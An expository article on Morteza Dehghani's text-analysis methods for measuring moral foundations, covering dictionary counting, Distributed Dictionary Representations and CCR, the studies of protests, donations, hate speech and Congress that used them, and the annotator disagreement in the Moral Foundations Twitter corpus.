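# Morteza Dehghani's methods for measuring moral foundations in text

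## From counting moral words to comparing word vectors, 2009 to 2018

Morteza Dehghani is a professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), with a doctorate in computer science and postdoctoral training in psychology, according to USC Dornsife's profile page, *Morteza Dehghani*. He is particularly interested in how extreme moral worldviews can lead to prejudice, violence and hate. With colleagues, he has built several widely used tools for measuring moral language in text, all based on one psychological theory. Researchers can use these tools to estimate which moral concerns writers express in thousands or millions of posts.

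### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed in the 2000s, sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, the foundations. The original version has five, and each has a virtue, which people ought to uphold, and a vice, which they ought to avoid. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), define them as follows:

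- Care is concern for looking after others. Its vice is harm.
- Fairness is concern for fair and equal treatment. Its vice is cheating, which includes exploiting people.
- Loyalty means putting one's own group first. Its vice is betrayal.
- Authority means submitting to authority and tradition. Its vice is subversion.
- Purity means keeping sacred things, such as the body or a relic, free of contamination. Its vice is degradation.

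A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality, but the tools in this section use the older five.

The virtue and vice of a moral foundation often appear separately in text. A post about someone getting hurt may not express any care, so researchers who work with language usually treat the five foundations as ten categories, one virtue and one vice for each.

Much of the interest in the theory comes from politics. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) summarises survey evidence that liberals in the United States rate care and fairness as somewhat more relevant to morality than conservatives do, while conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and purity much more strongly. Finding out whether politicians and voters also talk this way requires a method for scoring text.

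### Counting words

The first such method was the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009 and which lists words separately for each virtue and vice. They drew the words from thesauruses and their own discussions, and first tried the dictionary on sermons from progressive and conservative American congregations. The dictionary has 295 words, according to Stecker and Hopp's *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (2025).

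To score a text, software counts the words that appear on a given list and divides by the text's total word count. A 50-word paragraph with two words from the authority virtue list scores 4% on that category.

This works tolerably on a sermon, which is long enough for the matches to add up, but poorly on a tweet. Twitter capped posts at 140 characters for years and then at 280, so a typical post has perhaps 20 words. One match gives a score of 5%, but most posts have no match and score zero. A post saying that a landlord threw a family out in January may not contain a listed word, though most readers would see harm in it. Even formal prose has this problem when researchers score it one sentence at a time. When Stecker and Hopp scored party manifestos this way, most sentences contained no word from the MFD.

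A longer list misses fewer words but creates false matches, because counting software matches strings of letters, not meanings. Wang and Inbar give the example of the stem "happ*", which someone might add to catch "happy" and "happiness" but which also matches "happened" and "happenstance". Since most moral words are rare, adding or dropping one common word can change the results considerably.

Researchers measure these two errors by comparing a tool's output with labels from human readers. Precision is the share of the texts a tool flags that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of the texts in the category that the tool finds. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

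F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 tweets in a collection express care and a tool flags 40 tweets, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is about 0.43. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 0.53, so a tool can't get a high F1 by flagging only the few clearest cases. A short word list tends to reduce recall, and a carelessly long one reduces precision.

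### Comparing vectors

Dehghani's group wanted to keep the psychologists' word lists without requiring exact matches, so they used word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that gives a word's position in a space. An algorithm computes the numbers from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts are close together. For example, "car" and "automobile" are near each other even though they share few letters.

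*Measuring Moral Rhetoric in Text* (Sagi and Dehghani, 2014) presented an early version of this approach. Sagi and Dehghani used Latent Semantic Analysis, an older technique that derives word vectors from word co-occurrence, to measure how close a concept was to MFD keywords in a body of text. They called this closeness the concept's moral loading. In one application, they studied US Senate debates on abortion from 1989 to 2006 and found that Republicans used more purity and fairness language than Democrats.

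Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR) extended the idea to whole texts. Garten, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Dictionaries and distributions*, with Dehghani as the senior author, described a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a few seed words that stand for the category and look up the embedding of each.
2. Add these embeddings together and scale the sum to a length of 1. This gives one vector for the category.
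3. Do the same with all the words of the text that have an embedding.
4. Take the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products.

If **d** is the sum of the seed-word embeddings and **t** the sum of the text's embeddings, the moral loading of the text is

loading = (**d** · **t**) / (‖**d**‖ ‖**t**‖)

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This quantity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Some descriptions of DDR speak of averaging the embeddings instead of summing them. The result is the same, because the scaling removes any difference in length.

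In a two-dimensional example, two seed words have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and a text has two words with the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The seed embeddings sum to (1.8, 0.6), which has a length of about 1.90, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.95, 0.32). The text embeddings sum to (0.6, 1.8), which scales to (0.32, 0.95). The dot product of the two scaled vectors is 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.95, or about 0.6. Counting seed words would have given zero, because the text contains neither of them.

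Loadings are useful for ranking texts against each other, but a loading of 0.60 doesn't mean that a text is 60% moral, or even that it is moral at all. To decide whether a text is moral, a researcher has to set a cut-off or train a classifier on labelled examples, as Hoover and colleagues later did with DDR loadings.

The sum also ignores word order, so "the officer hurt the protester" and "the protester hurt the officer" have identical loadings on every category. Negation barely changes the result, since "this is not fair" differs from "this is fair" only by the small contribution of the vector for "not". Opposites can be hard to distinguish because people use words like "loyal" and "disloyal" in similar contexts, which makes their vectors fairly close. Each word also has only one vector, so "just" is represented the same way in "a just cause" and "I just got home".

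Irrelevant words also dilute the score. In the example above, the first word alone would have a loading of 0.82, but adding the second lowers the text's loading to 0.60. In a long document, a single moral sentence can have almost no effect on the score.

### The three studies of 2018

Garten and colleagues first tested DDR on a task unrelated to morality, sorting 2,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Word counting reached an F1 of 0.658, while DDR reached 0.763 with the best of several combinations of seed words and embeddings. A researcher without labelled data for comparing combinations should expect a somewhat lower score. DDR did better than counting even though film reviews are long and full of evaluative words, which ought to suit counting.

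The second study used 3,000 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, the storm that struck the eastern United States in 2012, with moral labels from human annotators. The team compared three ways of finding the moral content:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Counting words from the MFD | 0.275 |
| DDR with the full MFD | 0.485 |
| DDR with four seed words per category | 0.496 |

The middle row uses the same dictionary as the first row and changes only how the words are applied, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Cutting the dictionary to four words per category added only 0.011. The main argument for short seed lists is therefore convenience, since an expert can consider four words carefully and loses nothing by leaving out the other several dozen.

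An F1 of 0.496 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the flagged tweets would be wrong, and the method would miss about half of the true cases. Hoover and colleagues describe the 2018 sampling as a mix of random and semi-automatic selection, which raises the share of moral posts. On an ordinary stream of tweets, where moral posts are rarer, precision would probably be lower.

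In the third study, the team tested how long a seed list should be. They drew 5.1 million pairs of dictionaries at random and measured how well each pair performed. The best had about 30 words, probably because every word contributes to the sum, even marginal ones, so a long list represents its concept less accurately, while a very short one depends too much on the quirks of each word. Thirty is well above the four words per category in the tweet study, but those were hand-picked, and four words chosen by an expert may represent a concept as well as many random ones.

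More surprisingly, a seed list's semantic coherence, meaning how closely its words cluster in the embedding space, hardly predicted its performance. A researcher therefore can't tell a good seed list from a bad one by looking at the list alone, so someone has to label texts and test the list on them.

Garten and colleagues present DDR and counting as complementary. Counting is still better when the exact words matter. A researcher who wants to know how often politicians write "we" needs a count, because DDR would mix "we" with other pronouns that have similar vectors. A count is also easy to check, since anyone can look up the words that produced it.

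Jeremy Frimer, working with Dehghani, Graham, Haidt and Reihane Boghrati, also used embeddings to build a dictionary for word counting. They chose new seed words for each foundation and used vector similarity to find related terms. The resulting dictionary, the MFD2, has 2,103 words by Stecker and Hopp's figure, and researchers apply it by counting, as they do with the original.

### A probable slip in the seed list

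The 2018 seed words have had a long life. Hoover and colleagues reused them for tweets, and Stecker and Hopp translated them into German, Dutch and Spanish. Wang and Inbar print the list, with credit to Garten and colleagues, in this form:

| Foundation | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care | kindness, compassion, nurture, empathy | suffer, cruel, hurt, harm |
| Fairness | fairness, equality, justice, rights | cheat, fraud, unfair, injustice |
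| Loyalty | loyal, solidarity, patriot, fidelity | betray, treason, disloyal, traitor |
| Authority | authority, obey, respect, tradition | subversion, disobey, disrespect, chaos |
| Purity | purity, sanctity, sacred, wholesome | impurity, depravity, degradation, unnatural |

The table in the 2018 paper appears to swap two of these entries, listing the loyalty words under the fairness virtue and the fairness words under the loyalty virtue. The words themselves leave little doubt about which arrangement is right, but it is less clear whether the swap affected only the printed table or also the analysis. USC-CSSL's *DDR README*, the guide to the released software, covers installation and contains no seed words, so it can't be used to check.

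How much this matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. It is not a problem for a classifier that receives all ten loadings, because the classifier learns from the human labels how much weight to give each loading and does not use the loadings' names. It is also not a problem when a researcher uses DDR to pick high-scoring texts for annotators, provided the researcher takes equal numbers from every category.

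Exchanging the two lists can mislead anyone who reads the scores one at a time. Wang and Inbar read them that way in a study of 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2018. Democrats had higher loadings than Republicans in all ten categories, and the gap was smallest for the loyalty virtue, at 0.19 standard deviations. With the lists exchanged, the same data would have shown the parties closest together on fairness. Averaging virtue and vice into one score per foundation would help little, because half of the "fairness" score would then measure loyalty. The fix is to copy the list as Wang and Inbar print it and to check any earlier study that reports fairness or loyalty separately.

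### Questionnaire items in place of seed words

Several of DDR's weaknesses come from treating a text as a bag of separate words. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Ali Omrani and Dehghani proposed a successor, Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), which works with whole sentences. The researcher uses a language model to turn each item of a validated psychological questionnaire into a vector, then does the same with the text. The cosine between the two vectors is the score. Because the model processes the words together, order and context affect the result. Researchers can also draw on a century of tested psychological questionnaires instead of inventing a word list.

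The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is the natural source for moral foundations, but its items mostly affirm virtues. Stecker and Hopp needed separate scores for the vices, so they took those from a set of short stories about violations, such as someone behaving unfairly in a game.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, adapted CCR to classical Chinese. Modern questionnaires don't exist in that language, so they replaced each English item with a quotation of similar meaning from historical texts. CCR beat DDR on all three of their tasks, which were measuring how similar paragraphs are, sorting questionnaire items and measuring psychological constructs. They had also given their sentence models extra training on paragraphs from 667 historical articles and chapters about moral themes. This training explains some of the improvement, so the result is good evidence for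 the full method but weaker evidence for the questionnaire items themselves.

DDR remains in use. The guide *Neural Text Embeddings in Psychological Research* recommends it for abstract qualities expressed throughout a text, especially when a study spans several genres, and recommends CCR when the texts resemble the questionnaire in content, as answers to an experimenter's question often do. A model trained on labelled examples of depression may pick up correlated traits, such as gender or socioeconomic status. *From prediction to measurement* treats a failure to generalise to other kinds of text as a sign of this, and examines whether CCR generalises better than such models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) combines DDR and CCR by using DDR's word lists with vectors from a modern language model.

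A weakness of CCR is that a text can closely resemble a questionnaire item its writer disagrees with. A person who argues at length against obeying one's elders will write sentences that look a lot like an item in favour of it. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) raises a related problem with scoring speech against mental health questionnaires, which is that two items with similar wording match the same speech, whatever the speaker feels. Questionnaires for depression and for post-traumatic stress both ask about sleep in nearly the same words, so anyone who talks about sleeping badly will score high on both items, and the resulting correlation may reflect only the questionnaires' similar wording.

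## What the methods were used to study: social ties, donations, protests and hate speech

Dehghani's group and others have used these measures to study how moral language relates to behaviour, such as whom people follow online, whether they give money and whether a protest turns violent. In most of the studies, the researchers look for a pattern in a large collection of posts, then run experiments or surveys with a few hundred people to find out what might cause it. These two parts often measure different things, so an experiment can succeed without confirming the pattern in the posts.

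### Purity language and social ties

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. In *Purity Homophily in Social Networks* (2016), Dehghani, Johnson and colleagues asked which kinds of moral similarity matter for it. They collected 731,332 tweets from 220,251 users about the US government shutdown of October 2013, and left retweets out of the analysis. They scored the tweets with MFD words and Latent Semantic Analysis, the forerunner of DDR. They then mapped who followed whom and counted the links separating the two users in each of ten million random pairs. This distance is 1 if one user follows the other, and 2 if they are connected only through a third user.

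The average difference between users' purity loadings rose with each step of distance in the network, from 0.028 at a distance of 1 to 0.047 at a distance of 5. No other foundation showed such a steady rise. The pattern also held among liberals and among conservatives separately, so party alone doesn't explain it.

The association is weak, though. The correlation was 0.137, so purity differences account for less than 2% of the variation in distance. With ten million pairs, almost any correlation is statistically significant. When the team predicted distance from one foundation at a time, purity was the best predictor, but its typical error was only a third of one percent lower than the others' (0.6654 links, compared with about 0.6677 for each of the others).

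The tweets also can't show why connected users sound alike. People may follow those who share their concerns, or pick up the language of accounts they already follow. The topic may also make them sound alike. During the shutdown, Democrats called for a "clean" spending bill, meaning one with no conditions attached, and "clean" is on the MFD's purity list. A group of users who cared about the details of the legislation could therefore appear to care about purity. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review, gives a similar example from the 2019 Democratic primary debates, in which Pete Buttigieg dismissed criticism of an expensive fundraiser as an unfair "purity test".

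Two experiments give better evidence about causes. In the first, which the team preregistered, participants judged how wrong 20 actions were. They then read that a stranger had answered much as they had on four foundations but differently on the fifth, which the researchers picked at random. Among the 235 people in the analysis, those who were told they differed on purity wanted the most distance, both in how far away they preferred to sit on a bench and in how unwilling they were to admit the stranger to their close social circles.

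The second experiment reversed the set-up. Participants read that they were 92% similar to a stranger on one foundation, and the 557 people in the analysis wanted to be closest to the stranger when that foundation was purity. The choice of foundation explained only about 2.5% of the variation in their answers. Sharing purity did not make them see the stranger as closer to them in politics or religion, which counts against the idea that purity is merely a cue to political or religious similarity.

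Dehghani and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so these effects are causal. But they measured what people said they would do with a fictional stranger, and participants read a similarity score rather than a post. The experiments support the idea that shared purity values attract people, without testing whether purity words in tweets reveal those values.

### Appeals for donations

A study of charity shows how much a pattern in posts can differ from behaviour. Hoover, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral framing and charitable donation*, used DDR to score tweets posted during Hurricane Sandy and found that care and loyalty language tended to appear with talk of donating. They then tested hypotheses based on this pattern in preregistered experiments.

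People thought that care and loyalty appeals would motivate giving, but moral appeals had no reliable effect on hypothetical or real donations. The tweets alone would have suggested that charities should use moral appeals, though these results don't prove that such appeals never work. Hoover and colleagues conclude that exploratory work on social media is useful for generating hypotheses and that researchers should pair it with controlled experiments.

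An outside study of the fundraising site GoFundMe first described a correlation in causal terms, then softened the wording. The preprint, *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes* (2025), described loyalty appeals as "consistently effective" in attracting donations. The later version, *Moral Framing and Online Fundraising Outcomes*, reports only that loyalty language was positively associated with the number of donations and with engagement by supporters. The weaker wording is right because organisers choose their own words. A campaign for someone with a close-knit community may use more loyalty language and also attract more donors, whatever the appeal says. The results also varied by cause. Campaigns that stressed harm received more donations for emergencies and memorials but fewer for animals.

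### Protest and violence in Baltimore

Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died in April 2015 after suffering injuries in the custody of the Baltimore police. Protests followed over several weeks, some peaceful and some violent. Mooijman and Hoover (2018), with Dehghani and two computer scientists, studied these protests in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*. They proposed that people accept violence more readily when they moralize a cause, that is, see it as a matter of right and wrong, but mainly when they believe that others share their view. They called this belief perceived moral convergence.

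They bought about 19 million tweets from cities that had protests over Gray's death and analysed 18 million of them. They did not filter the tweets by topic. Three trained annotators labelled 4,800 tweets, which the team used to train a neural network for each foundation. The networks then labelled the rest as moral or not. The "moral tweet count" is the average of the counts for the five foundations.

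The first analysis compared 27 days, of which 12 had no protest, 11 had a peaceful protest and 4 had a violent one. Violent days had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without protest (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.8). Peaceful protest days showed no clear increase. Total Twitter traffic rose by only 8% on violent days and 7% on peaceful ones, too little to explain the increase in moral tweets. But four violent days is a very small sample, and people may have written moral tweets because they had just seen violence on the news.

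To find out which came first, the team compared tweets with arrests in the Baltimore area hour by hour. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another made from its own past values. Despite its name, the test can't establish a cause. Moral tweets predicted later arrests (p = 0.0002), and arrests also predicted later moral tweets (p = 0.04).

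When moral tweets over four hours were one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, a further model predicted 1.27 times as many arrests in the next hour (95% interval about 1.07 to 1.55). Arrests averaged 3.1 an hour, so the increase amounts to less than one extra arrest.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that moral outrage online leads to violence on the streets. There are several reasons not to:

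- Arrests come after violence, and the delay varies. If a riot begins at six, people tweet about it at seven and the police make arrests at eight, then the tweets predict the arrests even though they came after the violence.
- The tweets came from every city in the sample, but the arrests came only from the Baltimore area. Many of the people tweeting were nowhere near the protests.
- The hourly models, unlike the daily analysis, have no term for total tweet volume. A general surge in activity on Twitter could produce some of the result.

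Mooijman and Hoover call the hourly results suggestive, because the data are noisy and cover a short period. They also write that policymakers could use social networks to track and predict violence at protests. That claim goes well beyond this evidence, because they fitted their models to one wave of protests and did not test them on another.

The follow-up studies were about a different event, the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In a survey of 275 people, those who saw protesting against the far right as more of a moral issue were somewhat more accepting of violence against far-right protesters. Acceptance was 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional point on the five-point moralization scale, and political orientation made almost no difference to this relationship.

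Two experiments then tested the role of convergence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told either that most people in the United States shared their moral values or that few did. The table shows how much acceptance of violence rose with each point of moralization.

| Participants | Told that most people agree | Told that few people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 289 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

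Moralization was associated with acceptance of violence only among people who thought others agreed with them. The difference between these people and the other participants was barely significant in the smaller experiment (p = 0.049) but much clearer in the larger one, so the replication strengthens the evidence considerably. The larger experiment also suggested that this was because perceived agreement made people who moralized the protest more certain of their attitude.

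However, the researchers randomly assigned only the information about other people. They measured how much each participant already moralized the protest, so people who moralized it more may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed politics. The outcome was approval of violence, and few people who approve of violence in a questionnaire go on to commit any. The experiments are decent evidence that a sense of agreement strengthens the link between moral conviction and approval of violence. They can't resolve the ambiguity in the Baltimore data, because no participant read or wrote a tweet.

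### Prejudice and hate speech

The same research group later applied these ideas to hatred of minorities. USC Today describes a study led by Mohammad Atari, which found that members of an online cluster posted more hate speech the more they shared moral concerns. This fits the theory of convergence, but it is again a correlation, and people who already hate the same minority may seek each other out.

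In *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice*, Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021) measured moral values with questionnaires instead of text. They focused on loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call the binding foundations because they concern holding a group together. They used an online survey to estimate the average values of US counties and compared these with counts of active hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an organisation that tracks extremism. A county one standard deviation higher in binding values had 1.32 times the odds of hate groups, after the researchers adjusted for ethnic composition, education, poverty, voting and whether the county was rural.

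When the team compared counties only with others in the same state, the association shrank by about 40% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Differences between states, such as their history or laws, might therefore explain it. But the within-state comparison is less sensitive because counties in one state tend to be alike, so the question remains open.

The surveys of individuals gave stronger associations. Among 355 participants asked about Mexican immigrants, those who scored one standard deviation higher on binding values had about five times the odds of rating hateful acts, from Facebook posts to physical assault, as more justified. The pattern was similar in a survey of 511 people about Muslims, and controlling for political ideology made little difference in either survey. In both, participants' belief that the group had done something morally wrong accounted for part of the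 association. An experiment with an invented group, the "Sandirians", varied how immoral the group's behaviour seemed. This can test whether perceived wrongdoing makes hate seem justified, but it can't show that binding values do, because the experiment didn't vary participants' values.

*How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, an outside survey on lynching in Mexico, found a related pattern. People with more group-oriented, or "binding", morals tended to express more support for lynching, including willingness to take part, although some estimates were close to zero. Contrary to expectation, they were also more in favour of calling the police, perhaps because the binding foundations include respect for authority.

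Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues (2023) returned to text in *The (moral) language of hate*, which reports studies in three settings. The first used DDR to score nearly 50,000 sentences from English translations of 264 Nazi speeches and articles, together with *Mein Kampf*, and compared sentences that mention Jews with sentences that mention Germans. The second used word embeddings to study slurs in 25 languages, and the third examined 5.9 million posts on Gab, a far-right social network.

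Moral and hateful language were associated in all three settings. Purity language was prominent in the propaganda and on Gab, while the slurs were closer to loyalty language. The comparison of particular foundations was post hoc, so the difference between settings needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

The purity result is also hard to interpret, because the MFD's list for purity's vice, degradation, includes words about filth and disease that propagandists use to dehumanise people. A high purity loading may therefore mean that the writer sees a group as a moral threat, or only that the writer is calling its members dirty. Kennedy and colleagues checked DDR against human labels on 1,000 passages and found significant correlations for every category, which supports the measure in general but doesn't show what the writers believed.

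### Moral language in Congress

Outside researchers have also used DDR. Wang and Inbar applied it to the tweets, in which Democrats scored higher in all ten categories, and to 2,630,688 House and Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017. In the speeches, Democrats used clearly more moral language in only two categories, the virtues of care and fairness.

The use of moral language varied more consistently with whether a party held the majority than with which party it was. In each chamber, the minority party used more moral language in seven of the ten categories, whether it was Democratic or Republican. The main exception was that the majority party talked more about respect and obedience. On Twitter, Democrats' moral language rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, depending on the category, while the largest rise among Republicans was 0.22.

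This study is observational, and Wang and Inbar did not preregister it. But its speeches span a long period in which control of each chamber changed several times, and the same pattern appeared for both parties, so it is more convincing than a comparison at a single point in time. It also helps explain why studies of politicians' moral language have disagreed, since a study that covers only two years may reflect which party was in power. The choice of word list matters too, because in work by Jeremy Frimer that Wang and Inbar cite, the differences between liberal and conservative texts depended on the dictionary.

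### Whether posts reveal people's values

In surveys, conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals do, but Republicans in Congress did not use more language about these values than Democrats. Politicians choose words to win votes and attack opponents, so their speeches may be a poor guide to their convictions. Ordinary people have fewer reasons to be strategic, so their posts might be a better guide to what they believe.

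In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), Brendan Kennedy, Atari, Dehghani and colleagues compared 107,798 Facebook status updates by 2,691 people with the same people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Language carried information about people's values, but how much depended on the foundation. Across several methods of text analysis, purity was the easiest to trace and fairness the hardest. Finding little fairness language in someone's posts is therefore weak evidence that the person cares little about fairness.

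A statistical model can link people's values to their posts even when the posts contain no moral judgments. Someone who scores high on purity, for example, may be religious and post about church on Sundays, and the model can learn from that. Such a model may be useful for guessing people's values, but it doesn't measure how much they moralize.

Moral judgments are rare in ordinary talk. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023), Atari and colleagues asked people how often their conversations touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. Human coders found moral content in 4.7% of recorded snippets of daily conversation, and a computer analysis found it in 2.2% of Facebook posts.

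At that rate, a typical person in the 2021 Facebook study, with about 40 posts, would have written roughly one moral post. One post is far too little to show which of five foundations a person cares about most. This is less of a problem for averages over large groups, which is one reason to trust a comparison of two parties more than a score for one user.

Moral language was similarly rare in the Baltimore data. On average, the neural network found each foundation in about 8,200 of some 670,000 tweets a day, or a little over 1%. Hoover and colleagues chose topics for the Twitter corpus that they expected to contain a lot of moral language, including #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, but moral tweets were still too rare for them to rely on random sampling alone.

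## Two hand-labelled corpora and the disagreement among annotators, 2020 to 2026

Moral posts are rare, so training or testing a measure of moral language requires a large collection of posts that people have labelled. Dehghani's group has built two. The Twitter corpus of 2020 contains 35,108 tweets, and the Reddit corpus, first released as a preprint in 2022, contains 16,123 comments. Other researchers treat the labels as correct when they score new methods, but the annotators often disagreed about which posts were moral and in what way.

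### Choosing the tweets

Hoover and colleagues collected tweets on six topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. They added a seventh set, which other researchers had gathered to study hate speech. They wanted some topics associated with the left, some with the right and some with neither, because people moralize different subjects in different ways.

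Since random sampling would have found too few moral tweets, the team used DDR to calculate each tweet's loading on the ten virtues and vices. For each topic, they took the 500 tweets with the highest loadings in each category, plus 500 with loadings near zero. This gave about 5,500 tweets per topic before they removed duplicates.

This procedure makes moral language look much more common on Twitter than it is. The neural networks' counts in the Baltimore study imply that at most about 6% of its tweets were moral, but 31% of the Baltimore tweets in the corpus are moral by the annotators' majority vote. By the same measure, about 80% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets are moral.

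The selection may also favour DDR in later tests on the corpus. A tweet that describes harm without any word close to "cruel" or "harm" would probably have a low loading, so it could enter the corpus only among the 500 low-scoring tweets. Because most such tweets are missing, recall measured on the corpus is probably too high for DDR and other methods that depend on similar vocabulary. Precision may be too low, because the corpus also contains many nonmoral tweets that had high loadings. In the hate speech set, annotators judged 90% of the tweets nonmoral.

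### What the annotators had to decide

The annotators were 13 undergraduates at USC, who attended repeated training sessions. At least three of them labelled each tweet independently. They first decided whether it had any moral content. If it did, they chose the closest of the ten virtues and vices and added any others that applied.

The coding guide that Hoover and colleagues published with the corpus describes two kinds of ambiguity. One is about which foundation applies. The guide's example is the remark "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." This is plainly a moral judgment, but a secular liberal might mean that the state is violating women's rights, a matter of fairness, while a conservative Christian might mean that abortion is a desecration, a matter of purity. The annotators saw only the text, so they couldn't tell which the writer meant.

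Annotators also had to judge whether the person tweeting meant anything moral at all. The guide gives the example of someone announcing that they are going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute, which is about harm only if read literally. Annotators will mislabel jokes if they never guess at intentions, but if they guess freely they will read their own views into other people's tweets. Hoover and colleagues told them to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer intentions only when they had strong grounds.

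Hoover and colleagues could have trained their annotators to agree more often by giving them rules such as "every mention of prayer is purity", but they deliberately chose not to. In the early stages, annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels, but the team told them not to adopt shortcuts that would override their own judgment. The team argues that there is no objective standard for whether a tweet expresses purity, and that the nearest thing to one is agreement among some group of people. If trained readers disagree, the link between the tweet and the foundation may be weak. Drilling them until they agree, which the team calls "fabricating agreement", would hide that.

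This is a good argument against arbitrary rules but a weaker defence of the disagreement that remains. Annotators also disagree when they are tired or when the instructions are unclear, and the labels alone don't show why they disagreed.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose two annotators look for care in 100 tweets, with these results:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
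| First annotator: yes | 2 | 3 |
| First annotator: no | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 tweets, which sounds impressive. But each said "yes" only five times, so they would often have agreed by chance. If they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have said "yes" with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 and both "no" with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95. Together these come to 0.905. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

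kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When a label is rare, chance agreement is already so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted version, PABAK, avoids this by setting chance agreement at one half:

PABAK = 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88

The same annotators therefore look mediocre on one measure and excellent on the other. But PABAK has a serious weakness when labels are rare. If the two annotators had never agreed on a "yes", both marking 94 tweets "no" and splitting on the other 6, PABAK would still be 0.88, while kappa would fall slightly below zero. Another check is to treat one annotator as a classifier and score their labels against the other's. In the table, precision and recall are both 2 out of 5, so F1 is 0.40, which is more useful than 0.88 to someone who wants to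 find the moral tweets.

Hoover and colleagues used a form of kappa that allows more than two annotators. The table lists the topics from most to least moral. The last column is kappa for the nonmoral label alone, which measures how well annotators agreed on whether a tweet was moral at all.

| Topic | Nonmoral by majority vote | Kappa | PABAK | Kappa for "nonmoral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy | 19% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
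| Black Lives Matter | 30% | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| #MeToo | 33% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| All Lives Matter | 39% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2016 election | 47% | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Baltimore protests | 69% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Hate speech | 90% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Hoover and colleagues conclude that agreement is reasonably high after adjusting for prevalence and bias. But the gap between kappa and the adjusted measure, PABAK, is largest where moral tweets are rarest, which suggests that much of the adjusted agreement is on tweets without moral content. In an extreme case, only 11 of nearly 5,000 tweets in the hate speech set are labelled Care by majority vote, and PABAK is 0.97 while kappa is 0.10.

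Low kappas are common in this kind of work. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotions, and 0.46 for a collection of hate speech. The Twitter corpus has a kappa closer to that of GoEmotions.

The published table also has a column of pooled figures for all topics, but it is identical to the Hurricane Sandy column in every row and is almost certainly wrong. For care, PABAK is 0.63 for Sandy and between 0.64 and 0.97 for the other six topics. The average weighted by topic size is about 0.80, but the pooled column has 0.63. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the corpus's agreement as 0.16 to 0.46. These are the lowest and highest kappas in the duplicated column, so they describe only the Hurricane Sandy tweets. Across all topics, the kappas for individual categories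 run from −0.10 to 0.64.

### Ties and politics

Hoover and colleagues combined the annotations for each tweet by majority vote, but they counted a label if at least half of the annotators chose it. A tweet was therefore labelled as purity even if only two of its four annotators chose that label.

When an even number of people labelled a tweet, ties like this account for 61% of the labels in the election set and 63% in the #MeToo set. Four people labelled most of the election tweets, so about 1,800 of that set's 3,382 "majority" moral labels, more than half, rest on a tie.

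The rule also makes topics hard to compare. If each annotator has an independent 30% chance of seeing harm in a tweet, the tweet gets the label 22% of the time with three annotators, 35% with four and 16% with five. Most Black Lives Matter tweets had five annotators, most election tweets had four and most hurricane tweets had three, so some of the difference in how moral these topics appear may come from the number of annotators.

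The annotators' politics may matter too, because they decided whether tweets about the police, Donald Trump and All Lives Matter expressed respect for authority. Ten of the 13 described themselves as at least slightly liberal, one as moderate and two as at least slightly conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity.

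Hoover and colleagues expected a liberal sample from their student body. They released the data so that others could study the effects of this skew, but did not test for any themselves. Only two of the annotators were conservative, so it would be hard to separate the effect of being conservative from the habits of those two students.

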